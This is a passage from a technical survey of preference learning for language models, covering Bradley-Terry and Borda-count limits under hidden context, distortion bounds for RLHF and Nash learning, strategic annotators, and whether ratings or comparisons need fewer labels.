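The Bradley-Terry model can rank options differently from their mean utilities even when the majority prefers the option with the higher mean in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example. Option A is worth 10 to 60 percent of people and 0 to the rest. Option B is worth 3 to 90 percent and 1 to the other 10 percent, all of whom get nothing from A. Option C is worth 2 to everyone. The mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, but B beats C 90 percent of the time. B's average win rate against the others is therefore 65 percent and A's is 60, so the model ranks B first. Xing's example of limited attention had almost the same win rates, but there they arose because people overlooked differences, not because they wanted different things.

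### When the two methods agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks options by mean utility if the hidden context adds an independent error to each option and the errors all have the same distribution. They also assume a mild condition, which normal and uniform errors meet, so that a small advantage in utility raises the chance of winning. Under these assumptions, if A has a higher mean than B, A beats any third option at least as often as B does and beats B more than half the time, so A has a higher Borda count.

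The theorem doesn't require the errors to follow the Gumbel distribution that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but it guarantees only the right order, not the right distances. It fits careless slips fairly well but doesn't fit the Pell Grant information, whose value differs far more between students than that of something such as a tip about essay writing.

### Why no analysis of comparisons can recover the mean

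Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no replacement for the Bradley-Terry model can recover mean utility from the same comparisons. Their proof requires only two options.

Suppose everyone values option A at 0. In one population, half of people value option B at 3 and half at −1, so its mean utility is 1. In another population, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its mean utility is −1. If people always choose the option they prefer, B wins half of its comparisons with A in both populations. Any algorithm that is given only these comparisons must give the same answer for both populations about which option has the higher mean utility, so it will be wrong about at least one, however many comparisons it is given.

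Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerned one person's trade-offs between prompts, but when labels come from different people, the problem can arise with just one prompt and two replies. Random errors can help only if they reveal how strongly each person feels, and a learner with one anonymous answer per person can't tell who is wavering.

### Should strong feelings count for more?

The Borda count can also be written as an average over people, or more generally over contexts:

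Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z)),

where F_z(x) is the share of options worth less than x in context z, with ties counting half. In other words, regression averages utilities, while preference learning ranks options by their average percentile. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, an improvement from the average to one standard deviation above it moves a reply from the 50th percentile to the 84th. An equal improvement from two standard deviations to three moves it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. Borda count therefore gives less weight to extreme utilities.

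That is bad for the students who need the grant, because their large gain counts for little more than a small one. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A percentile can't exceed 100, so nobody can dominate the result by caring, or appearing to care, a thousand times as much as everyone else.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for averaging people's utilities. The zero of each person's scale is arbitrary, and adding 5 to all of one person's utilities doesn't change her choices. But it can change the answer given by a rule such as "choose the reply that gives its worst-off user the highest utility". They prove, under weak conditions, that only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural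 choice.

The model assumes that everyone answers with the same amount of randomness, which provides a common unit of utility. The preferences of someone who is twice as distracted as the others then count for half as much. The argument therefore supports averaging utilities once people share a unit, but it doesn't establish that random errors provide a fair one.

Borda count needs no common unit, but it depends on which other replies are in the data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users give replies A, B and C utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest mean utility. B also has the highest Borda count if C makes up 2 percent of the alternatives and A and B are equally common. If C's share rises to 4 percent, A has the highest Borda count, even though no one's utilities have changed. DPO has the same weakness because its implied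 rewards also rank replies by Borda count.

The next example concerns summaries. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preference, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have a mean value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3 percent of comparisons with each of the others. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that later training can magnify such small errors. With a drift penalty of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e³, or about 20.

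Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated utilities for three political groups from how often each group gave each of four answers. "Not at all likely" had the highest mean utility, but the Borda winner was a milder answer that no group ranked first. Moving a fifth of the probability between the alternatives changed the Borda winner. So realistic proportions can produce the problem, though respondents were describing themselves, not choosing an answer for everyone to receive.

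### Exaggeration and strategic answers

Both methods give people a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose five annotators compare every pair of three possible chatbot policies, A, B and C. Three annotators rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7, so A comes first. If both supporters of B falsely say they prefer C to A, A's total drops to 6 and B comes first.

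With ratings, a single dishonest supporter of B can make B win. Suppose three of five annotators prefer A and two prefer B, and each gives 5 stars to their favourite, 4 to their second choice and 1 to C. A averages 4.6 and B averages 4.4. If one supporter of B gives A one star instead of four, A's average falls to 4.0. With comparisons, one dishonest supporter could only have produced a tie. Stated prices are even easier to exploit, because people can exaggerate without limit unless they have to pay.

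An annotator who sees a few random pairs and doesn't care how the finished model behaves has little reason to try any of this. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who may coordinate.

A different voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem among the field's basic impossibility results. Under this theorem, when three or more options can win, any rule that always picks a single winner either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

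Payments offer a way around the theorem. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who divides a task, such as reducing electricity use, among people whose costs are private. The planner asks each person to compare possible allocations, fits a Bradley-Terry model to her answers and chooses the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost. Each person then pays a charge equal to the extra cost that accommodating her imposes on the others. Her own cost plus the charge equals everyone's total cost minus an amount she can't influence. She therefore does best when the planner minimizes the true total, and answering honestly helps the planner do that.

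Because the planner only estimates the costs, a person can still gain slightly by lying. Landolt and colleagues prove that the maximum gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions each person answers, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it. The guarantee requires real payments, costs that follow a known formula with unknown weights, and a known level of randomness in people's answers. These conditions are plausible for an electricity market, but a developer seems unlikely to charge users for their influence on a chatbot.

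An and Du describe methods, developed mainly for auctions, in which a neural network learns the rules of the mechanism. One approach penalizes the network during training for the most that anyone could gain by lying. Calculating the penalty requires a search for the best lie, and if the search misses it, the rules can look more resistant to lying than they are. Designing the network so that no one can gain by lying avoids the search but restricts which rules the network can learn.

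### Learning a range of utilities

A developer can at least try to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a distribution of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version, a network reads a reply and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution. If an annotator chooses A over B,

loss = −log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

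This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated errors and a separate spread for each option. Comparisons can reveal the spread because a divisive reply beats some excellent replies and loses to some poor ones, so its chance of winning changes slowly with the quality of its opponent. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values, so it can represent a reply that people either love or hate.

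In a simulation, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. Each option from 0.8 up was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its mean utility also equalled its number. Option 0.75 wins 85 percent of its comparisons, while option 0.9 wins only half. The scores from ordinary preference learning followed these win rates, as the theorem predicts. The distributional models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a much wider spread of utilities.

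The researchers then used Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which annotators judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The prompts made it easy to guess which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, and measured how much of the variation in utility came from the replies themselves:

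r² = variance of the mean utilities / (variance of the mean utilities + average variance within a reply).

The normal version had an r² of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both. The figures for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions. However, the normal version had an r² of 0.53 on mixed labels, and the categorical version had the same r² on harmlessness labels alone, so a developer can't diagnose hidden context from a single r² without something to compare it with.

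They also collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows how often each reward model gave the harmful reply the higher score, and how often its scores matched human choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious models scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

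| Reward model | Labels | Harmful reply scored higher (%) | Agreement on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious categorical model scored the harmful reply higher about half as often as the standard model did, but its agreement on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower. The improvement came entirely from the caution, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean. The researchers mixed the criteria deliberately and tested only the scores, not a chatbot trained on them. A developer who knows which criterion each annotator used could train two separate reward models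 and combine them.

Caution suits this case because the low end of the distribution reflects a judgment about safety, but it would be a mistake for the college chatbot. The Pell Grant information is worth −1 to most students, so its 1st percentile is −1, and a cautious model would never show it. The impossibility theorem also applies to distributional models. They infer the mean by assuming a shape for the distribution, and their loss treats the utilities of the two replies as independent even though the same annotator judged both.

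### How much average utility can be lost

The impossibility theorem shows that comparisons can lead to the wrong choice, but not how bad the mistake might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where the rationality parameter β is the same for everyone. A user choosing between the best and worst possible replies picks the best 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and 99.3 percent if β is 5.

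A training method's distortion is

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model,

for whichever population makes this ratio largest, given unlimited comparisons. The averages are over both users and the model's random replies, so they combine the two senses of expected utility. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

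(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 if β is 1 and 2.53 if β is 5, and it approaches β/2 as β grows.

The loss arises because the probability of choosing a reply is a curved function of the utility gap. The curve is steep near zero and flat for large gaps, so many weak preferences can cancel out a few strong ones. Let β be 5, and suppose 2.5 percent of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. The minority chooses A 99.3 percent of the time, and the majority chooses it 48.75 percent of the time. Overall, A and every other reply each win almost half of their comparisons, so the learner can't identify A from the comparisons. Yet A's average utility is about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times the others' average of about 0.01.

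If the curve were a straight line, an option's average win rate would rise with its mean utility, and Borda count would rank the options correctly. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range, so the unavoidable distortion is close to 1. The worst-case distortion increases as choices become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about strength of preference.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof replaces the curve with straight lines. For any utilities between 0 and 1,

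σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))) − ½ ≤ β · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)),

where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Let x be a reply from the Nash policy and y a reply from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's, and L/ℓ is the bound above.

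The guarantees for standard RLHF are weaker. With no limit on how far the trained model may drift from the original one, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β for large β and at most (L/ℓ)², which is 6.4 if β is 5. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, most comparisons involve a reply C that the original model hardly ever gives, so the limit restricts the trained model to A and B. For example, suppose β is 10 and one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Almost everyone prefers C to both A and B, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because a few users strongly prefer B to C. RLHF therefore scores B above A, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high.

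*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies annotators compare and the replies the original model gives, not from RLHF itself. The loss increases with the size of the mismatch. If the replies match and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, though perhaps with a larger constant. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by having annotators compare replies sampled from the model they are about to train.

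Gölz and colleagues point out that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard also fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many kinds of users. The top-ranked model could therefore be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. All of these bounds are for the worst possible population, so they don't measure the typical loss.

### Different replies for different groups

So far, one policy has had to serve everyone. If half of users want only reply A and half want only reply B, any such policy satisfies half of them on average, but a service that knows each user's group could satisfy them all. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the theory to such services. Its algorithm keeps a policy for each group that the developer names in advance. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' policies, and her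 one comparison updates the policies and weights of all her groups.

With enough data, the algorithm matches Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. It measures each group's loss against the best single policy for that group. The distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite reply, provided the limit on drift lets the model always give that reply.

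Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They converted each training participant's ratings into a single comparison and used other participants' ratings to measure utility. Among six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the algorithm, 1.28 under Nash learning, and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

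The simulated choices contained no errors except when ratings were tied. The theoretical bound is infinite for choices like these, so the algorithm did much better than the theory guaranteed. Results were similar when the researchers added random errors. However, they chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, and they assumed that a point on the rating scale was worth the same to everyone.

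### Several answers from the same person

Anonymous comparisons can't show why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of replies that each win half the time. Perhaps everyone finds the choice close and answers at random. Perhaps half of people always prefer one reply and the rest always prefer the other. Or perhaps nobody can say which is better, and people guess because the form requires an answer. A developer might want to average out the disagreement in the first case, personalize the model in the second and ask a better question in the third.

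Asking the same people twice identifies the second case. Count a choice of reply A as +1 and a choice of reply B as −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person disagrees with herself) = τ/2.

If everyone answers at random, two people disagree half the time and one person contradicts herself half the time, so τ is 0. If people are evenly split and each always gives the same answer, two people still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts herself, so τ is 1. Guessing looks the same as answering at random, so the developer also needs to let annotators decline to choose. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her preferences, so someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than she does.

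Asking each person to make the same comparison more than once still may not reveal mean utility. In the two populations from the impossibility proof, everyone would give the same answer every time, so the populations would still look identical. Repetition helps more if people waver as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the example with a devoted minority of 2.5 percent, people would repeat their answer about 51.2 percent of the time when A was one of the replies and 50 percent of the time otherwise, so enough repeated answers would reveal which reply was A.

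Collecting several comparisons from each user helps only if the learning method uses the fact that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning in this setting, because both methods ignore which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues modify DPO to use pairs of labels from the same user. Ordinary DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of someone with average utilities, and the paired labels make it possible to correct approximately for the difference. If every type of user labels every pair, the best policy can be learned exactly, but Shirali and colleagues prove that any DPO-style loss that does so can use only the pairs on which all types agree. To use the rest of the data, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type.

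Rankings of three replies can distinguish populations that comparisons of two can't, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. In one population, half of people rank the replies B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In another, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. People split evenly on every pair in both populations, but A is everyone's second choice in the first population and the favourite of half and last choice of the other half in the second.

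The same example shows that pairwise data limits which voting rules a developer can apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only Borda count can be calculated from pairwise win rates. To choose the reply with the most first places or the fewest last places, a developer would need each annotator's whole ranking.

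## How many labels each method needs

Developers pay for every label, so they also want to know whether a learner learns more from ratings or comparisons. Ratings seem to be better value. We can work out from the ratings of two replies which one scored higher, but we can't recover the ratings from a comparison, so it seems that a learner can never do worse with ratings.

### Scoring and comparing the same things

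Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 workers, who got one of two versions at random. One version asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The other presented the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted how often these comparisons, and the ones workers made directly, were wrong. The tasks about taglines and search results had no correct scores, so for those they counted how often workers disagreed with each other.

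A later version of the paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), gives different figures for some tasks. The table shows the error in percent from both versions.

| Task | Compared (2014) | Scored (2014) | Compared (2015) | Scored (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 17 | 20 |
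| Spelling mistakes | 40 | 46 | 40 | 42 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 20 | 29 |
| Advertising taglines | 29 | 31 | 44 | 42 |
| Relevance of search results | 22 | 27 | 31 | 35 |

Direct comparisons had the lower error on all seven tasks in the 2014 version and on six in the 2015 version. The most striking result, for distances, mostly disappeared in the later version, so comparisons have a real but usually modest advantage.

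Workers also finished the comparison version sooner on every task. For the photographs, the median was 31 seconds for comparisons and 70 for stated ages. Some of the saving may come from giving fewer answers, since ten photographs make only five separate pairs. (Stating a price as well as a choice added much less time in Whitfill and Slocum's study.)

The argument for ratings fails because people may not make the same comparisons that their ratings imply. Someone who can't tell whether a circle fills 20 or 30 percent of a box may still see at once that it is bigger than the circle next to it.

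### How much noise is too much

A comparison may be less noisy, but it has only two possible answers, while a score can have a hundred. Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about this trade-off. Suppose we want to estimate the quality of d items from a large number of labels, n, which we spread evenly over the items or over all pairs of items. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ_o that of the noise in a comparison, and suppose comparisons follow Thurstone's model. With the best possible method, the worst-case squared error per item is

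d · σ_c² / n for scores,

and between c₁ · d · σ_o² / n and c₂ · d · σ_o² / n for comparisons.

The numbers c₁ and c₂ depend on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise, but not on d or n. With either kind of label, twice as many items need twice as many labels for the same typical error, and halving that error takes four times as many labels. The choice between the two kinds therefore depends on the noise per label, not on the number of items or labels.

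We can't tell from the theorem how low the noise in comparisons has to be for them to need fewer labels than scores, because c₂ is at least 400,000 times as large as c₁. As a rough estimate for a large set of closely matched items, a comparison contains about 64 percent as much information as a numerical report of the difference with the same noise. Comparisons then need fewer labels if their noise variance, σ_o², is less than about 1.27 times that of scores, σ_c². If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, σ_o² would be twice σ_c², and we would need 57 percent more comparisons than scores. Comparisons are therefore worth collecting if people compare more accurately than they score and subtract, as they did on most of the seven tasks.

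Shah and colleagues also used the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the items' true values on three tasks. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error than scores on distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a lower one on piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a slightly lower error on spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Comparisons gave a better ranking on all three tasks. The rescaling favours comparisons because it ignores the absolute values, such as distances in miles, that only scores can provide.

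They advise measuring the noise in both kinds of answer on a few questions with known answers before choosing which kind to collect. Most questions about chatbot replies have no known answer, so a developer could instead repeat some questions and count how often annotators contradict themselves, but this wouldn't reveal a bias that affects an annotator's answers the same way each time.

### When ratings are biased

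*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies ratings whose averages put options in the right order but distort the differences in reward between them. In the main example, an option with a true reward of r, between 0 and 1, gets an average rating of r².

This distortion makes bad options hard to tell apart. If r is close to zero, an error of 0.01 in the average rating can mean an error of 0.1 in r. In the worst case, the reward lost by choosing the wrong option shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of labels, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings. If comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. When the data cover some options poorly, a standard cautious algorithm may never find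 the best option, however many ratings it gets, because a few wild ratings can make a rarely rated option look good.

These results assume that only the ratings are distorted. Comparisons lose their advantage when Ji and colleagues apply the same distortion to them. For two options with average ratings between 0 and 1, they state that ratings need fewer labels than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise is at most 4.

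That limit seems too high. If we split n ratings evenly between the two options, and the ratings have normally distributed noise of variance σ², the estimated gap has variance 4σ²/n. With n comparisons, the variance is about 4/n. Ratings therefore need fewer labels only if σ² is below about 1, which still allows noise as large as the whole scale. The result also depends on comparisons being very noisy. When rewards differ by at most 1, people under the Bradley-Terry model choose the best possible option over the worst only 73 percent of the time.

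Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have probably worked well in practice because they are less biased and noisy than people's ratings.

### Lopsided pairs teach little

The variance of 4/n applies to evenly matched options. In general, if A beats B with probability p, the observed win rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The logistic curve has a slope of p(1 − p), so a small error in the win rate becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the score gap. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore about

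(p(1 − p)/n) · 1/(p(1 − p))² = 1/(n · p(1 − p)).

Each label contributes p(1 − p) units of information. For a score gap of g,

1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g),

which is 4 when the gap is 0 and 56.6 when it is 4. Measuring a gap of 4 thus takes about 14 times as many labels as measuring a gap of 0 equally precisely. For a standard error of 0.2, we need 100 labels at a gap of 0, about 1,400 at a gap of 4 and about 75,000 at a gap of 8. When one option nearly always wins, we learn quickly that it is better, but very slowly how much better. (Limited attention adds to the cost. In Xing's model, halving the attention that people pay to a small difference quadruples the number of labels needed to measure it.)

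Measuring a large gap in steps takes far fewer labels than measuring it directly. Suppose two options are 8 apart. We can place three more options between them, so that neighbours differ by 2, and compare only neighbours. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, adding up the four estimated gaps gives the same precision from about 3,800 labels in total.

### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs matters even if all the options are closely matched. Suppose we have 20 items in two clusters of 10, and annotators compare every pair within each cluster but only one pair across the clusters. If we spread the labels evenly over these 91 pairs, only one label in 91 compares the clusters directly. Any estimate of the gap between an item in one cluster and an item in the other depends on that one pair and includes its error. To measure a typical gap of this kind to the same precision, we need 6.7 times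 as many labels as we would if annotators compared all 190 pairs. With two clusters of 100, we need about 52 times as many.

Shah and colleagues prove that, with d items and n comparisons, the worst-case total squared error grows in proportion to d²/n if the comparisons connect the items well. It grows at least as fast as d³/n if the comparisons form two clusters joined by one link, or a long chain in which annotators compare each item only with the next. Shah and colleagues also tested five patterns of comparison by having workers judge circles, ages and distances, with 140 workers per task. Comparing all pairs generally worked best and the chain worst.

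Annotators don't need to compare every pair. They can compare pairs that form an expander, a graph in which each item has only a few partners but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. The error then grows at the same rate as when they compare all pairs. If each of 200 items has six partners, annotators compare 600 pairs instead of 19,900.

Comparing every item with one central item also achieves this rate. However, if the central item is much worse than the others, it will lose almost every comparison, and we will learn little about how the others differ.

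### Large differences in reward

The same thing can happen when developers collect new comparisons during training. If they always compare the improving model's replies with the original model's, the new replies eventually win nearly every time, so an excellent reply gets almost the same labels as a good one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as the reason earlier guarantees required a number of labels that grew exponentially with R, the largest difference in reward between two replies. They instead train in stages, with the model from each stage becoming the opponent for the next, which is like measuring a large gap in steps. During training, they also reward the model for replies that might beat the opponent, which makes it more likely to try uncertain ones. They prove that the number of labels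 then grows no faster than R⁷, apart from logarithmic factors.

This bound is a big improvement only when R is large. R⁷ exceeds e^R until R reaches about 21, and exceeds e^(2R) until R reaches about 7. The measured gains were also small. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate after three rounds was 91.2 percent when both replies came from the latest model and 89.4 percent when one came from the original. The full method reached 73.3 percent on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4 percent for repeated rounds of DPO.

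Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, steer training towards replies that past comparisons say little about. Their method represents each pair of replies by the differences between their features and keeps a record of the differences it has seen. It adds a bonus proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where ψ is the list of differences for a new pair and V summarises those for past pairs. Suppose 99 past pairs differed by one unit in formality and none differed in their use of examples. With the simplest settings, a new pair that differs by one unit in its use of examples gets a bonus ten times as large as one that differs by one unit in formality. The method outperformed the alternatives in their experiments, but its guarantee still includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

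### Choosing the next question

A learner can also choose which replies to show an annotator. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter language model write 16 replies to each prompt. They added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which made a prediction about every pair of replies. The system then asked for a comparison of the pair whose predictions varied most.

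One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The system estimated that it would learn least from comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", and most from comparing "positive" with "Neutral." A pair isn't worth asking about if all the networks already predict that both responses are equally likely to win.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The researchers write that earlier methods of this kind had reported two- to fivefold gains. The tenfold saving comes both from choosing better pairs and from updating the language model after every 64 prompts, whereas ordinary RLHF collected all its labels on replies from the original model. The researchers predict that the new method with a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion, but they got this thousandfold gain by extending the fitted curves far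 beyond the data.

The annotators were also simulated. A larger reward model provided scores, and the Bradley-Terry model converted them into random choices. No hidden context therefore affected the choices, and the learner's assumptions about annotators' errors were exactly right. The saving in labels could be smaller with real annotators.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to find the better reply in every pair with as few labels as possible. Their simpler method keeps a confidence interval for each score gap and asks about the pair with the largest value of

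width − |estimated gap|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. If the value is negative, the interval excludes zero, so the learner already knows which reply is better and can move on. A method that looks only at the width would keep asking about that pair.

For example, suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, a method that uses only width needs d/ε² labels, while Zhao and Jun's needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their method predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. It also did better at picking the best of eight replies, although some of these differences were within the margin of error.

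The theory assumes that there are no exact ties, since no number of labels could show which of two equally good replies is better. Near ties may not be worth many labels either, since choosing wrongly lowers expected utility (averaged over the model's random replies) only slightly. A question is more valuable if its answer could change an important decision, as in the method Chajewska and colleagues designed for patients. Close calls were the most useful in Laidlaw and Russell's quarantine example, however, because they revealed a trade-off that applied to every other case.

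### What response times add

Annotation software can easily record how long each answer takes. Researchers usually interpret these times with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in utility. She answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option, so she usually answers faster when her preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that if we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

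We can calculate how much response times would help in the ideal case, where we know the threshold and the clock measures only the time spent deciding. In units where the choice alone contains p(1 − p) of information, the choice and time together contain tanh(g/2)/(2g), where g is the score gap. The table shows how many answers we would need to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| Score gap | Better option wins (%) | Choices only | Choices and times |
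|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 88 | 238 | 131 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 1,415 | 207 |
| 8 | 99.97 | 74,574 | 400 |

Response times add nothing when the options are evenly matched, but they help a great deal when one is strongly preferred. An annotator who always chooses the same option may still choose it faster when the utility gap is 8 than when it is 4. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a method whose estimates converge at a rate of 1/n under the drift-diffusion model. The method also works with other models of how people decide.

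Using response times would probably save far fewer labels on chatbot replies. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) assumes that the time a person spends on anything other than deciding is known and the same for every question. But an annotator may need a minute to read two long replies and only seconds to choose between them, so differences in reading time could easily hide differences in decision time. *ResponseRank* makes its comparisons within groups, relies on weaker assumptions, and doesn't estimate the full distribution of response times.

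Response times may also help when annotators want different things. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that when labels don't record who gave them, a learner can't both converge to the right answer and use the labels efficiently. The paper therefore adds response times, and assumes that each annotator follows the drift-diffusion model with their own utilities. Quick answers could then reveal a minority with strong preferences, such as the students who need the Pell Grant, as the work of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggests.

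## How well each method carries over to new cases

Developers use a fitted score mostly on replies that nobody has labelled, so it matters which method carries over better to new replies. To find out, researchers have to hold everything else fixed, including the prompts, the replies and the care that annotators take. If one team collects ratings of essays and another collects comparisons of computer programs, the prompts may explain any difference in the results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that did little better than guessing on hard pairs after training on either of two popular datasets, apparently because the labels were so noisy. Labels that noisy would hide any advantage of one method over the other.

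### The same replies, rated and compared

Wang and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker Nvidia, therefore collected both kinds of label for the same pairs of replies. Annotators rated each reply on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two replies on a six-step scale, which ran from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better" and did not allow ties. Three to five people compared each pair.

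The two kinds of label mostly agreed. The difference between two replies' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences, and annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal ratings.

The researchers filtered the comparisons heavily. For each pair, they kept the three most similar labels and averaged them. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even these three labels differed widely, and the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

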